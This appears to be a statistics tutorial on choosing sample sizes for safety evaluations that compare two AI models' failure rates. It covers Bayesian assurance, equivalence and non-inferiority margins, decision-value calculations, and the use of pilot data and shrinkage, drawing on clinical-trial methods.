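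Aloufi and colleagues attribute the increase to the experts' relative pessimism, since both thought the assumed rise fairly ambitious. But their central estimates were close to it. On the analysis's log-odds scale, a rise from 13.2% to 21.6% is an effect of 0.59, and the two priors had means of 0.54 and 0.60. Uncertainty seems to matter more. The first expert's prior had a standard deviation of 0.36, which caps assurance at Φ(0.54/0.36), or 93%, so only a very large trial can reach a target of 90%. The second expert was about as optimistic as the original plan and much surer than the first, with a standard deviation of 0.19, but this prior still required nearly twice the original sample size. Part of that increase probably comes from the priors for variation between ambulance stations, which the original calculation had fixed at single values.

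For the second outcome, time to treatment, the priors instead lowered the required sample size. The original calculation required 564 patients to detect a 30-minute reduction, which the planners regarded as the smallest worthwhile effect. The experts expected reductions of 120 and 60 minutes, and all three priors gave a sample size of 150, or one patient per station.

Drug companies now use assurance calculations routinely. Temple and Robertson, who work at GSK, say they are commonplace there, both for designing studies and for telling managers how likely a study is to succeed. The sycophancy studies described earlier used ordinary power calculations instead.

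### What an 80% target means

In the running example, the assurance of 67% for 314 prompts reflects both the developer's doubt about whether B is better and the evaluation's ability to show it. Only the second depends on the design. Kunzmann and colleagues mainly criticise assurance for combining the two, and they separate them by asking what should count as a "success". Assurance as O'Hagan and colleagues define it includes every significant result in favour of the new treatment, even if the true effect is zero or too small to matter.

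Suppose the developer considers improvements below 2.5 points not worth having. With 733 prompts, the 80% assurance then breaks down as follows:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Significant result, true improvement of at least 2.5 points | 76% |
| Significant result, true improvement between 0 and 2.5 points | 4% |
| Significant result, no true improvement | less than 0.1% |
| No significant result in B's favour | 20% |

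False alarms contribute almost nothing, which is typical when the prior mean is well above zero, but trivial improvements contribute more. Whether trivial improvements should count depends on who will use the result. Kunzmann and colleagues observe that a company with a short horizon may care only about getting a significant result, whereas a regulator wants results that are both significant and correct. A developer who wants a favourable figure for a release announcement may differ from an outside evaluator in the same way.

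If only the first row counts as success, no sample size can give an 80% chance of success, because the prior probability of an improvement of at least 2.5 points is just under 80%.

The usual targets of 80% and 90% power therefore don't work as targets for assurance. An 80% power target means the same thing in every study, but whether 80% assurance is easy to reach, or even possible, depends on the prior. Kunzmann and colleagues describe a case in which the probability of a worthwhile effect is only 51%. A trial with 80% power on average over the worthwhile effects then has a 41% chance of success. Raising that chance to 50% would require more than 98% average power, and therefore a very large trial of a treatment that has a 49% chance of not having a worthwhile effect.

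A good design can have low assurance. Temple and Robertson describe a hypothetical drug programme that ends with two large trials, each with 90% power to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. At the outset, the drug has a 50% chance of being little better than a placebo, and if it works, the expected effect is 0.2. The assurance that both final trials succeed is 21%. Larger trials would raise it a little, but it is low mainly because of doubts about the drug.

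A developer can build the same kind of doubt into the design prior. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate probability on there being no effect. If the developer thought there was a 30% chance that B's changes had made no difference to safety, and otherwise kept the N(0.05, 0.03²) prior, the assurance with 733 prompts would fall from 80% to 57%. No number of prompts could then raise it above about 67%.

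### Averaging only over real improvements

One remedy is to leave out the cases in which there is nothing to find, by averaging power only over differences above zero, or above the smallest difference that matters. Kunzmann and colleagues call the result expected power, and others have called it conditional expected power. (Temple and Robertson's "conditional assurance" is a different quantity, the assurance of a later study given that an earlier one succeeds.) This average can approach 100% with any prior, so the usual 80% and 90% targets make sense again.

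In the running example, the choice of condition changes the answer considerably:

- Over all differences in the prior, an average of 80% takes 733 prompts.
- Over true improvements of any size, it takes about 550. An average of 90% takes about 1,380, compared with 3,230 for 90% assurance.
- Over improvements of at least 2.5 points, the original 314 prompts already give 81%.

The last figure partly rescues the ordinary power calculation. If small improvements don't matter to the developer, 314 prompts were a reasonable choice.

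However, because assurance is an average, it can be high even when power is low for some plausible differences. With 733 prompts, there is an 18% chance that the true difference is so small that the evaluation has less than 50% power to detect it. The near-certain detection of large differences makes up for this in the average, but the evaluation would still probably miss a 2-point improvement in a developer's model.

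A stricter rule, which Kunzmann and colleagues call the quantile approach, allows no such compensation. The planner requires, for example, a 90% probability that power will be at least 80%, given that the effect is worthwhile. They compare the rules on a hypothetical cancer trial, in which effects above 0.05 standard deviations are worthwhile and the prior has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.2:

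| Rule | Patients |
|---|---|
| 80% power for the smallest worthwhile effect | 3,140 |
| 90% probability of at least 80% power | 834 |
| 80% expected power | 218 |
| 50% probability of at least 80% power | 120 |

All four sample sizes come from the same prior and the same test, and the largest is 26 times the smallest. Even the trial with 80% expected power has roughly a one-in-five chance of less than 50% power. Kunzmann and colleagues consider expected power a reasonable compromise, but there is no standard level of certainty for the quantile rule.

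Given this spread, a planner should publish more than a single summary number. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend calculating power over the whole plausible range, with the average as an addition. For 733 prompts, the developer could report power of 14% for a true difference of 1 point, 57% for 2.5 points, 93% for 4 points and 99% for 5 points. Readers who distrust the prior can then find the power for the difference they believe is right.

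### Optimistic priors

A design prior can also make a study too small. For SPEEDY's second outcome, the experts' confidence would have cut the sample from 564 patients to 150. A trial of that size would probably have missed a true reduction of 30 minutes, which the planners considered worthwhile. The pathway's own leaders supplied the priors, and leaders often expect their projects to succeed.

Developers of AI models are in the same position. The table shows how the running example changes under other design priors, with V fixed at 0.10.

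| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Ceiling | Prompts for 80% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 3 points | 99% | 202 |
| 5 points | 0 (certain) | 100% | 314 |
| 5 points | 1 point | over 99.9% | 345 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 95% | 733 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 84% | about 6,300 |
| 2.5 points | 3 points | 80% | impossible |

Raising the prior mean from 5 to 7.5 points cuts the evaluation from 733 prompts to 202. If the true difference is 5 points, 202 prompts give only 61% power. Overconfidence also reduces the number of prompts. A developer who was sure of the difference to within a point or so would run less than half as many as one whose prior has a standard deviation of 3 points.

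An ordinary power calculation is as easy to manipulate as one that uses a design prior, because a planner who wants a small study can assume a large δ. A design prior sets out the planner's beliefs in full, so critics can dispute or replace them. A cautious evaluator would repeat the calculation with a sceptical prior and also check the power at the smallest difference that matters. If 202 prompts give poor power at that difference, an optimistic prior does not justify accepting that sample size.

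In a hybrid design, an optimistic prior can lead to a missed difference, but it does not increase the rate of false alarms, because the final analysis ignores the prior. The risk is particularly serious when the evaluation is meant to detect regressions, because a developer who is confident that an update is harmless may plan a study too small to show otherwise.

### Sizing a study by its Bayes factor

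All the calculations so far concern whether the evaluation will show that B is safer. An evaluator may also want evidence that the two models are equally safe, which a non-significant result does not provide. Weiss (1997) proposes a method that treats the two conclusions more alike in *Bayesian sample size calculations for hypothesis testing*.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Under the hypothesis of no difference, δ is zero. Under the alternative, δ follows a prior such as N(0.05, 0.03²), and the probability of the data is an average over that prior. A Bayes factor of 20 in favour of the alternative means that the observed results were 20 times as probable under it. Weiss uses the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, with a common scale on which a value between 3 and 5 (a factor of about 20 to 150) is strong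 evidence and a value above 5 is very strong. The planner chooses n so that the Bayes factor will probably pass a chosen cut-off.

One of Weiss's two kinds of cut-off, the relative cut-off, is set so that the study wrongly rejects the hypothesis of no difference 5% of the time. In Weiss's example, single observations have a standard deviation of 5, and the effect has a prior mean of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1. The classical formula gives 50 observations for 80% power, while Weiss's method needs 66. Weiss's method is practically an assurance calculation, since the formula above also gives 80% at 66 observations if we replace 1.96 with 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test. The classical figure uses the stricter 1.96, and 80% assurance at that cut-off would take 88 observations.

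An absolute cut-off requires a fixed strength of evidence, such as a logarithm of 3, and needs much larger studies. In the running example, about 1,650 prompts give an 80% chance of evidence that strong in B's favour, more than twice the 733 needed for a significant result.

Strong evidence for equality is harder still to obtain. Weiss found that the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of no difference has a maximum, which in the notation used here is

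½ ln(1 + nτ²/V) + m²/(2τ²).

The first term grows slowly with n. In Weiss's example, the logarithm can't exceed 2.65 with 67 observations, and raising that limit to 5 takes 10,061. For Models A and B, 314 prompts can favour equality by at most about 8 to 1, even if the results match perfectly. A factor of 20 becomes possible only at about 2,700 prompts, and very strong evidence at about 152,000.

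Strong evidence of equality is hard to get because the prior under the alternative gives some probability to differences very close to zero. Data that show no difference fit those values almost as well as they fit exact equality, so they can't separate the two hypotheses. Weiss suggests two compromises, either dropping the demand for strong evidence of equality or requiring only that the Bayes factor favor the true hypothesis. With 65 observations, the Bayes factor favors the true hypothesis 93% of the time if there is no effect and 82% of the time if there is one.

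Exact equality is the wrong hypothesis to test in most comparisons of AI models, because a model and its successor will almost never have identical failure rates. A developer deciding on a release would also ignore a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

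## Planning for precision, equivalence or the value of a decision

A planner who chooses 314 or 733 prompts wants to detect that Model B is safer than Model A. A developer may instead want to know how much safer B is, whether B is no worse than A, or which model to release. *Goals, Power, and Sample Size*, which works through a textbook chapter by the psychologist John Kruschke in code, defines power as the probability that a planned study reaches its goal, so the term covers all of these aims. In the running example, with one repetition and V = 0.10, the size of the evaluation depends heavily on the aim.

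| Aim | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Detect a true improvement of 5 points, with 80% power | 314 |
| Estimate the difference with a 95% interval 4 points wide | 961 |
| Show that B is at most 2 points worse, with 80% power if the models are equally safe | 1,963 |
| Show that the models are within 2 points of each other, with 80% power if they are equally safe | about 2,630 |
| Get the best value from a release decision, if a point of failure rate costs $1 million and an agent attempt $10 | about 740 |

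### Precision

The full width w of a 95% interval for the difference is 3.92 standard errors, or 3.92√(V/n). Solving for n gives

n = 3.92² × V / w²,

which is 961 prompts for a width of 4 points. With 314 prompts the interval is 7 points wide. If the evaluator then observes an improvement of 5 points, the interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5. That is enough to conclude that B is safer, but the true improvement could be barely worth having or could have nearly eliminated the failures. With 961 prompts, the same observation gives an interval from 3 to 7.

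The formula doesn't contain the true difference, so the planner doesn't have to guess it. A precision goal also avoids the limit that a vague prior puts on assurance. In an example from *Goals, Power, and Sample Size*, with a prior based on a poll of only 10 voters, no further sample, however large, has an 80% chance of showing that a candidate has a majority. But with a similarly vague prior, polling about 90 more voters gives an 80% chance of a 95% interval less than 20 points wide.

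Evaluators don't know the interval's exact width in advance, because it depends on V, which they have to estimate, or, for a single failure rate, on the rate itself. An evaluator who plans for a rate of 2% and finds 10% gets an interval about twice as wide as intended. Joseph, Wolfson and Berger proposed several ways of handling this in 1995, and *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Binomial Proportions* (M'Lan, Joseph and Wolfson, 2008) compares them. The methods that use averages take them over the results that the design prior predicts.

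- The average length criterion fixes the interval's probability, usually at 95%, and takes the smallest n for which the average width meets the target.
- The average coverage criterion fixes the width and takes the smallest n for which an interval of that width holds, on average, at least 95% of the posterior probability.
- The worst outcome criterion demands both the width and the probability for every possible result. A modified version demands them only for a set of likely results.

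The choice of criterion matters when the prior is vague. For estimating one rate to within an interval 5 points wide, using a prior that favours rates near 0 and 100%, M'Lan and colleagues calculate that 617 observations are needed under the average length criterion and 910 under average coverage. Intervals are very short for rates near 0 or 100%, so they offset overlong intervals for middling rates when lengths are averaged. Averaging coverage allows less of this offsetting because coverage can't exceed 100%. The worst case, a rate of 50%, would take about 1,540 observations.

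A planner can also require a high probability that the interval will be no wider than a target width. This is assurance with success defined as meeting that target. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* that an investigator may gain little from an interval narrower than the target but care a lot if it is wider.

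Suppose the developer thinks V is equally likely to be 0.07, 0.10 or 0.13, and wants an interval 4 percentage points wide. The average length criterion gives 946 prompts, and the average coverage criterion gives about 975. An 80% probability of meeting the target requires 1,249, because the planner must then allow for the noisiest case, V = 0.13. These sample sizes are closer together when the noise is easier to predict. In *Bayesian power analysis*, Kurz (2019) simulated a comparison of two groups. The average width met the target with about 65 people per group, 80% of the widths met it with 70, and the widths in all 100 simulations met it with 85.

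Such probabilities are only as accurate as the predictions behind them. In *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026) choose the size of each round of blood testing so that the next interval will probably be narrow enough. In a simulation where the rate of infection changed without warning, the calculated probability stayed at 96%, but only 89% of the intervals were narrow enough during the change. An evaluator who plans with noise estimates from an older model may also overestimate the chance of getting a narrow enough interval.

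### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

Developers often want to report that an update has not made a model more dangerous. A test that finds no difference between the two versions doesn't establish this, because the test may be too small to detect one. The table compares two rules for a case where the updated model, B, is 5 points more dangerous than the original, A. Under the first rule, B passes if the test finds no difference. Under the stricter rule, B passes only if the whole 95% interval rules out a regression of more than 2 points.

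| Prompts | "No significant difference" | B passes the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 65% | 0.2% |
| 314 | 20% | less than 0.1% |

A developer who runs fewer prompts is more likely to get the answer they want under the shortcut. The stricter rule gives them a reason to run more, because a small evaluation makes it harder for B to pass.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated two rules for deciding whether to release a model update tested on 32 separate groups of examples. The update was allowed to lose at most 2 points in any group, but it lost 2.2 in one and gained 8 in each of the others. A developer who released the update unless a test detected harm would have released it 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a developer who required proof that every loss was within the limit.

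The 99.7% is less serious than it sounds, because the loss exceeded the limit by only 0.2 points and hardly any test of that size could have detected it. The effect of adding groups is more worrying. The lenient rule released the update 92.7% of the time with a single group, and it became even easier to pass with more groups because the correction for multiple tests made harm harder to detect in each one.

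The strict rule also makes it hard for an acceptable model to pass. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on public data sets of digits, no update passed, even one that raised average accuracy, because the data sets had too few examples to prove anything. The same difficulty arises when a developer requires B to pass in several harm categories. If B must pass all of them, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but with 80% power in each of four independent categories, a model as safe as A would pass all four only 41% of the time.

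### Non-inferiority, equivalence and Kruschke's rule

The stricter rule is a non-inferiority test. The planner sets a margin, the largest regression that would not matter in practice, and B passes if the interval excludes any larger regression. An equivalence test limits the difference between the models in both directions, and the range between the two limits is the region of practical equivalence. The evaluator concludes that the models are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside this region.

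Kruschke's rule is a Bayesian version that uses the highest-density interval, the range that contains 95% of the posterior probability and in which every value has a higher density than any value outside. It has three possible results:

- If the interval lies entirely inside the region of practical equivalence, the analyst accepts that there is no difference for practical purposes.
- If the interval lies entirely outside the region, the analyst rejects "no difference".
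- If the two partly overlap, the analyst withholds judgement.

With a flat analysis prior and normal noise, this interval is the same as the ordinary 95% interval, so the sample sizes follow from the power formula. To show that B is at most 2 points worse when the models are in fact equally safe, the evaluation has to separate a true difference of zero from a limit 2 points away:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,963.

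Showing equivalence takes more prompts because noise can push the interval past either limit. To keep the total risk of missing true equivalence at 20%, the planner allows 10% at each limit, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and gives about 2,630 prompts. With 961 prompts, the interval is 4 points wide and would almost never show equivalence, because it fits between −2 and 2 only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero.

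These figures assume that V stays at 0.10 and that the true difference is zero. The required number of prompts depends heavily on the second assumption. If B is really 5 points safer, 161 prompts are enough to show that it is at most 2 points worse. If B is 1 point more dangerous, which the margin permits, showing this takes 7,849 prompts. With the developer's prior, N(0.05, 0.03²), the original 314 prompts have an 84% assurance of showing non-inferiority, because the developer expects B to be safer.

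Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, object that Kruschke's rule can give a different result when the analyst changes the scale, because doing so can change which values have the highest density. In their example, a hamster correctly judges 32 of 47 pieces of cheese, and its owners count any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing. On the probability scale, the highest-density interval runs from 54% to 80%, entirely above the guessing range, so the owners conclude that the hamster is not guessing. On the odds scale, the interval starts at 1.02 and the guessing range extends to 1.13, so the two overlap and the owners have to withhold judgement.

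The objection is correct, and it applies to safety evaluations, where failure rates are often close to zero, posteriors are skewed and analysts like to work in log-odds. Etz and colleagues propose using an interval that leaves 2.5% of the posterior in each tail, which takes no extra work. Its limits are the same percentiles of the posterior on every scale.

### Choosing the margin

Claims of equivalence often lack the margin needed to check them. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a cheaper version of an existing one) performs about as well as the original. None declared a margin in advance, and ten gave no number at all. Singh also examined 309 published comparisons from one vendor. With a margin of 2 points, 17% were large enough and close enough to show equivalence, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% could show neither.

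However, Singh's recommended sizes are too small. The formula uses 0.84 where equivalence requires 1.28, so the power is about 60% instead of the stated 80% when the models are truly equal. For a typical pair of models that disagrees on 12% of items, Singh lists 1,855 items for a 2-point margin. With the same 5% error rate on each side, 80% power requires about 2,570 items.

Models with equal average scores can also differ on individual items. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons in Singh's full collection, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those 145 it got different items right. A safety evaluator who finds equal failure rates should still check which prompts each model fails on, since B may have stopped helping with fraud and started helping with something worse.

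*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical criterion, such as a service agreement, and declaring it before seeing the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of machine-learning methods, fixed a 2-point margin in advance and justified it partly on the grounds that a paired comparison could not show anything smaller. That is a weak reason in safety work, because a regression that the evaluation is too small to rule out can still be harmful.

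The size of the margin also depends on the subject. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models had measurable differences of up to 4.8 points between the two languages and still counted as equivalent. This margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but a developer who used it could call a model that fails 19% of the time equivalent to Model A, which fails 10% of the time.

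An evaluator who can't settle on a margin can report the smallest one the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a test of what language models can report about their own computation. If A and B fail equally often, the smallest supported margin is 3.5 points with 314 prompts and 1.4 points with 1,963. Readers can then compare it with the regression they would tolerate.

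### The value of a better decision

According to Manathunga and colleagues, the British statistician Dennis Lindley criticised interval criteria in 1997 because these criteria limit width and probability without weighing the value of the result against the cost of sampling. He proposed choosing the n that maximises expected benefit minus sampling cost.

Suppose the developer has to release B or keep A, and each percentage point of failure rate costs $1 million over the life of the model. The loss is linear, so releasing B gains $5 million if its failure rate is 5 points lower than A's and loses $2 million if it is 2 points higher. The prior for the difference is again N(0.05, 0.03²), and each prompt costs $20, which covers one agent attempt by each model.

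1. Without an evaluation, the developer would release B, because the expected improvement is 5 points.
2. The evaluation has value only if it can change that decision. After n prompts, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, with a weight of V/τ² = 111 prompts, and the observed difference, with a weight of n. The developer keeps A if this average is below zero.
3. Seen from the planning stage, the posterior mean is itself uncertain. It is normal with mean m and standard deviation s = τ√(n / (n + V/τ²)).
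4. Averaging the losses that the developer would avoid by keeping A gives the expected value of the evaluation,

L × s × [ φ(m/s) − (m/s) × Φ(−m/s) ],

where L is the cost of a point, m and s are in points, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information. Subtracting the cost of the runs gives the quantity to maximise.

| Prompts | Expected value | Cost | Net benefit |
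|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,300 | $2,000 | $3,300 |
| 314 | $25,700 | $6,280 | $19,400 |
| 738 | $41,200 | $14,760 | $26,400 |
| 1,256 | $47,800 | $25,120 | $22,700 |
| 3,230 | $54,600 | $64,600 | −$10,000 |
| no limit | $59,500 | – | – |

The best size is 738 prompts. Even perfect knowledge would be worth only $59,500, although millions are at stake, because the developer is already 95% sure that B is safer. Results from 738 prompts have less than a 4% chance of changing the decision. The 3,230 prompts needed for 90% assurance would cost $10,000 more than they are worth. Any number between 500 and 1,000 gives a net value within $2,000 of the maximum, so the planner doesn't have to find the exact optimum.

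This approach can recommend a sample size even when no size would meet an assurance target. With a prior mean of 2.5 points instead of 5, no number of prompts gives 80% assurance, but the best size for the release decision is about 1,430. The evaluation is worth more than it was with a prior mean of 5 because the developer has more reason to doubt B.

Making a decision can also take less data than making a precise estimate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues planned a study of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will get worse. Deciding whether to use the model required considerably fewer patients than estimating precisely how well its predicted risks matched actual outcomes.

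### Can anyone put a price on a wrong release?

One objection is that the loss L is unknown. Manathunga and colleagues prefer a target interval width because health agencies can't say in advance how better information will improve health. A developer would find it just as hard to put a value on one more failure per hundred prompts about grooming or self-harm. The loss may also be nonlinear if a single failure can cause a disaster.

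Payoffs can be measured in units other than dollars. In *bayesian experimental design part iii* (2015), a researcher is 95.6% sure that a cream works and scores a correct decision as 1 and a wrong recommendation as −5. The expected score is 0.736 without a trial and 1 with a perfect trial, so a trial can add at most 0.264. The researcher still has to express the cost of recruiting patients in the same units.

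*Current sample size conventions* suggests maximising value divided by cost, which avoids having to express both in a common unit. In the running example, this gives about 245 prompts however much a point of failure rate is worth. This insensitivity is also the method's weakness, because the developer would stop at 245 prompts even if each point cost $100 million.

Defenders of Lindley's approach reply that any choice of n already implies a cost, whether or not the planner states it. Kunzmann and colleagues make a related point about trials, where the choice between 80% and 90% power is fairly arbitrary unless someone connects it to what the trial is worth. In the running example, the planner can run the calculation backwards and ask which L would make a given size the best one:

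| Prompts | Usual justification | Implied cost of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 314 | 80% power | $310,000 |
| 733 | 80% assurance | $1 million |
| 3,230 | 90% assurance | $14 million |

Raising assurance from 80% to 90% makes sense only for a developer who values safety 14 times as highly as one who would choose 80%, even though the change looks small and technical.

Power and losses correspond exactly in simple cases. *Relationship Between Bayesian and Frequentist Sample Size Determination* (Inoue, Berry and Parmigiani, 2005) considers a test for distinguishing two values a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A one-sided 5% false-positive rate and 90% power require 857 observations. A Bayesian who thinks the two values equally likely, regards both mistakes as equally bad and wants to be right 92.8% of the time also needs 857. If the gap between the values halves, both approaches need 3,426.

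The reply is right that a planner can't avoid the question by not answering it, but the implied cost depends on the prior as well as the sample size. With a prior mean of 2.5 points, 733 prompts imply about $300,000 per point instead of $1 million. The calculation also lets the developer's prior influence the release decision, which an outside reviewer may not accept. For both reasons, it is most useful as a check on a sample size chosen in another way. If 314 prompts make sense only when a point of failure rate costs $310,000, someone at the company should be willing to defend that figure.

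Planners should also state whose costs the value per point includes. Below about $240,000 per point, no evaluation in this example is worth its cost, so the developer would do best to release B untested. A developer who counts only lawsuits and lost customers might arrive at a value that low. A regulator who also counts harm to users and values a point at $10 million would ask for about 2,700 prompts.

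## Prior estimates from pilots and earlier models

Most of the Bayesian sample sizes for Models A and B, including the 733 prompts for 80% assurance, are based on one design prior, N(0.05, 0.03²). A developer can build a prior like this from data on how much earlier updates changed the failure rate, or from a pilot, which is a small trial run of the evaluation on the two models themselves.

### Building the prior for Models A and B

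Suppose the developer has measured eight earlier updates on similar prompts. The updates lowered the failure rate by an average of 4 percentage points, and the measured improvements had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Part of that spread is measurement noise. If each measurement had a standard error of 1.8 points, the true improvements had a standard deviation of √(4.4² − 1.8²) ≈ 4.0 points. The developer can therefore use N(0.04, 0.04²) as the prior for B's improvement.

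The developer then runs about 50 prompts once on each model, and A fails on three more of them than B. That is an improvement of 6.3 points, with a standard error of √(0.10/50), or about 4.5 points. The planner combines the two sources by weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

1. The earlier updates have a precision of 1/4² = 0.0625 and the pilot has 1/4.5² = 0.049.
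2. The combined mean is (0.0625 × 4 + 0.049 × 6.3) / (0.0625 + 0.049) = 5.0 points.
3. The combined standard deviation is 1/√(0.0625 + 0.049) = 3.0 points.

This is N(0.05, 0.03²), with 56% of the weight on the earlier updates and 44% on the pilot.

A planner who put the raw pilot figure of 6.3 points into the ordinary power formula would choose 198 prompts, which gives an assurance of only 56% under the combined prior. One failure more or less in the pilot would also have changed the sample size substantially. The formula would have given about 450 prompts if A had failed on two more prompts than B instead of three, and about 110 if A had failed on four more.

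The earlier updates aren't enough either, because with N(0.04, 0.04²), 80% assurance takes about 9,900 prompts. A $1,000 pilot at $10 per run greatly reduced that number. But if the pilot had found no difference, the combined mean would have been 2.2 points, and no number of prompts could have given 80% assurance.

Collecting data on more past updates would be of limited help because the 4-point standard deviation is real variation between updates. A hundred earlier updates would give a precise average but would not show whether B is one of the better ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found the same pattern in a related problem, predicting the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models from the scores of older ones. Revealing a few of a new model's own scores improved the predictions more than adding more old models.

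### Why a small pilot is a poor guide to the difference

Because the power formula divides by δ², a modest error in a pilot's estimate of δ becomes a large error in n. If B's true improvement is 5 points, the evaluation needs 314 prompts. If many planners each ran a 50-prompt pilot and put the result into the formula, the middle 90% of their answers would range from about 50 to about 29,000 prompts.

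*How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) examines power calculations in political science. Of 580 studies registered in 2024 that gave a reason for their sample size, 84 based the expected effect on a pilot or an earlier study, and 246 gave no source for their inputs. In one simulated case, a planned study of 900 people had a true power of about 96%, but estimates of that power from 50-person pilots varied widely and were about 20 percentage points too low on average.

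The paper's simulations overstate how much sample sizes calculated from pilots vary. The simulated pilot estimates vary four times as much as the paper's own formula implies, apparently because the simulation didn't divide them by the outcome's standard deviation of 4. For a small effect that requires 2,008 people, the paper reports that even a 5,000-person pilot gives estimates between 311 and 170,683. With the formula's noise level, the range is about 1,070 to 5,100. A 100-person pilot would still be useless, with a range of about 150 to 135,000.

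The problem gets worse when researchers run the main study only if the pilot suggests a feasible sample size. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, describe the resulting follow-up bias. Pilots that overestimate the effect lead to smaller planned studies, which are more likely to go ahead. Suppose B is truly 5 points safer and the developer can run at most 500 prompts. The main evaluation would go ahead after 59% of pilots, and its average power would be about 50% instead of the intended 80%.

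A related habit is to continue only if the pilot looks "promising". If t is the pilot's estimate divided by its standard error, the power formula reduces to

n = 7.85 × (prompts in the pilot) / t².

A developer who runs 50 pilot prompts and goes ahead only if t is between 1 and 2 will end up with 98 to 392 prompts, regardless of which models are tested. Liu and Yamamoto conclude that the pilot's results don't affect the range of possible sizes. (The range they print is a quarter of the correct values because they omit a factor from their own formula.) The results still determine where n falls within the range, but this rule also leads developers to abandon many worthwhile evaluations. With a true improvement of 5 points, t would be below 1 in 45% of pilots.

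### Exaggeration

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives two measures of how far a significant result can mislead. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The other measure is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Both depend only on power. At 80% power the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12, but it rises quickly once power falls below 50%.

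Their main example resembles a small safety evaluation because it compares two percentages. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for the other parents, a difference of 8 points with a standard error of 3.3. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. Even if the real difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

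The 50-prompt pilot has 20% power if B is truly 5 points safer. Only differences of at least 8.8 points are significant, and these average 11.3 points, an exaggeration ratio of about 2.3. A developer who planned on 11.3 points would run 62 prompts, which gives 24% power to detect the true difference. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* describes a similar case, in which planning on an inflated effect from an earlier study gives a trial 19% power instead of 80%.

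Published results have the same bias even if each study was honest, because journals prefer significant findings. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, makes this point about researchers who plan a replication by taking the original study's effect at face value. The bias can be large. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) calculates that a clinical trial with the median power of 13% overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 if it reaches significance. A developer who reads that a new training method cut harmful answers by 10 points should expect a smaller improvement from using it.

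### How shrinkage corrects the exaggeration

The precision-weighted average already contains the remedy. It can be written as

combined mean = 4 + 0.44 × (pilot estimate − 4),

so every pilot result moves more than halfway back towards the average of earlier updates. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A pilot estimate of 11.3 points becomes 7.2, and the requirement for 80% assurance is then about 230 prompts, instead of the 62 that the raw figure suggests.

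Suppose many updates have true improvements that follow N(0.04, 0.04²), and each has its own pilot. The highest pilot results are due partly to good updates and partly to luck. Among updates whose pilots show an improvement of 11.3 points, the true improvement averages 7.2 points. This average already accounts for the pilot result, so it remains correct for a developer who looks only at impressive pilots.

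van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove a version of this for effects that vary around zero. As researchers select more strictly for large estimates, the bias of the raw estimate grows, but the bias of the shrunken estimate vanishes. They also prove that when power is below 50%, 95% confidence intervals around significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

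Shrinkage depends on the prior being right, as van Zwet and Cator acknowledge. If B is a breakthrough that is truly 12 points safer, the combined mean will average 7.6 points, and the developer will run more prompts than necessary. For a safety evaluation, that is usually a less serious mistake than running too few.

Some statisticians would not use pilots to choose the effect size at all. Liu and Yamamoto advise researchers to plan mainly for an effect they have substantive reasons to detect, and to report the uncertainty if they do use a pilot. However, Gelman and Carlin warn that an effect chosen for its importance can also be larger than the true effect is likely to be. A design prior addresses both concerns reasonably well because it includes the pilot's uncertainty in the power calculation, and the planner can still check power at the smallest difference that matters.

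### Estimating the noise from earlier results

The planner also needs the between-prompt variance ω² and the within-prompt variances σ²_A and σ²_B. Earlier evaluations are a good source if someone kept the result of every run and each model answered each prompt at least twice. With K repetitions per prompt, estimating these variances takes four steps.

1. For each prompt and model, calculate the share of runs that failed, p̂.
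2. For each model, average p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) over all prompts. This estimates σ². For example, a prompt with one failure in five runs contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4 = 0.20.
3. For each prompt, subtract B's share from A's, and calculate the variance of these differences across prompts.
4. Subtract (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K from that variance. The remainder estimates ω².

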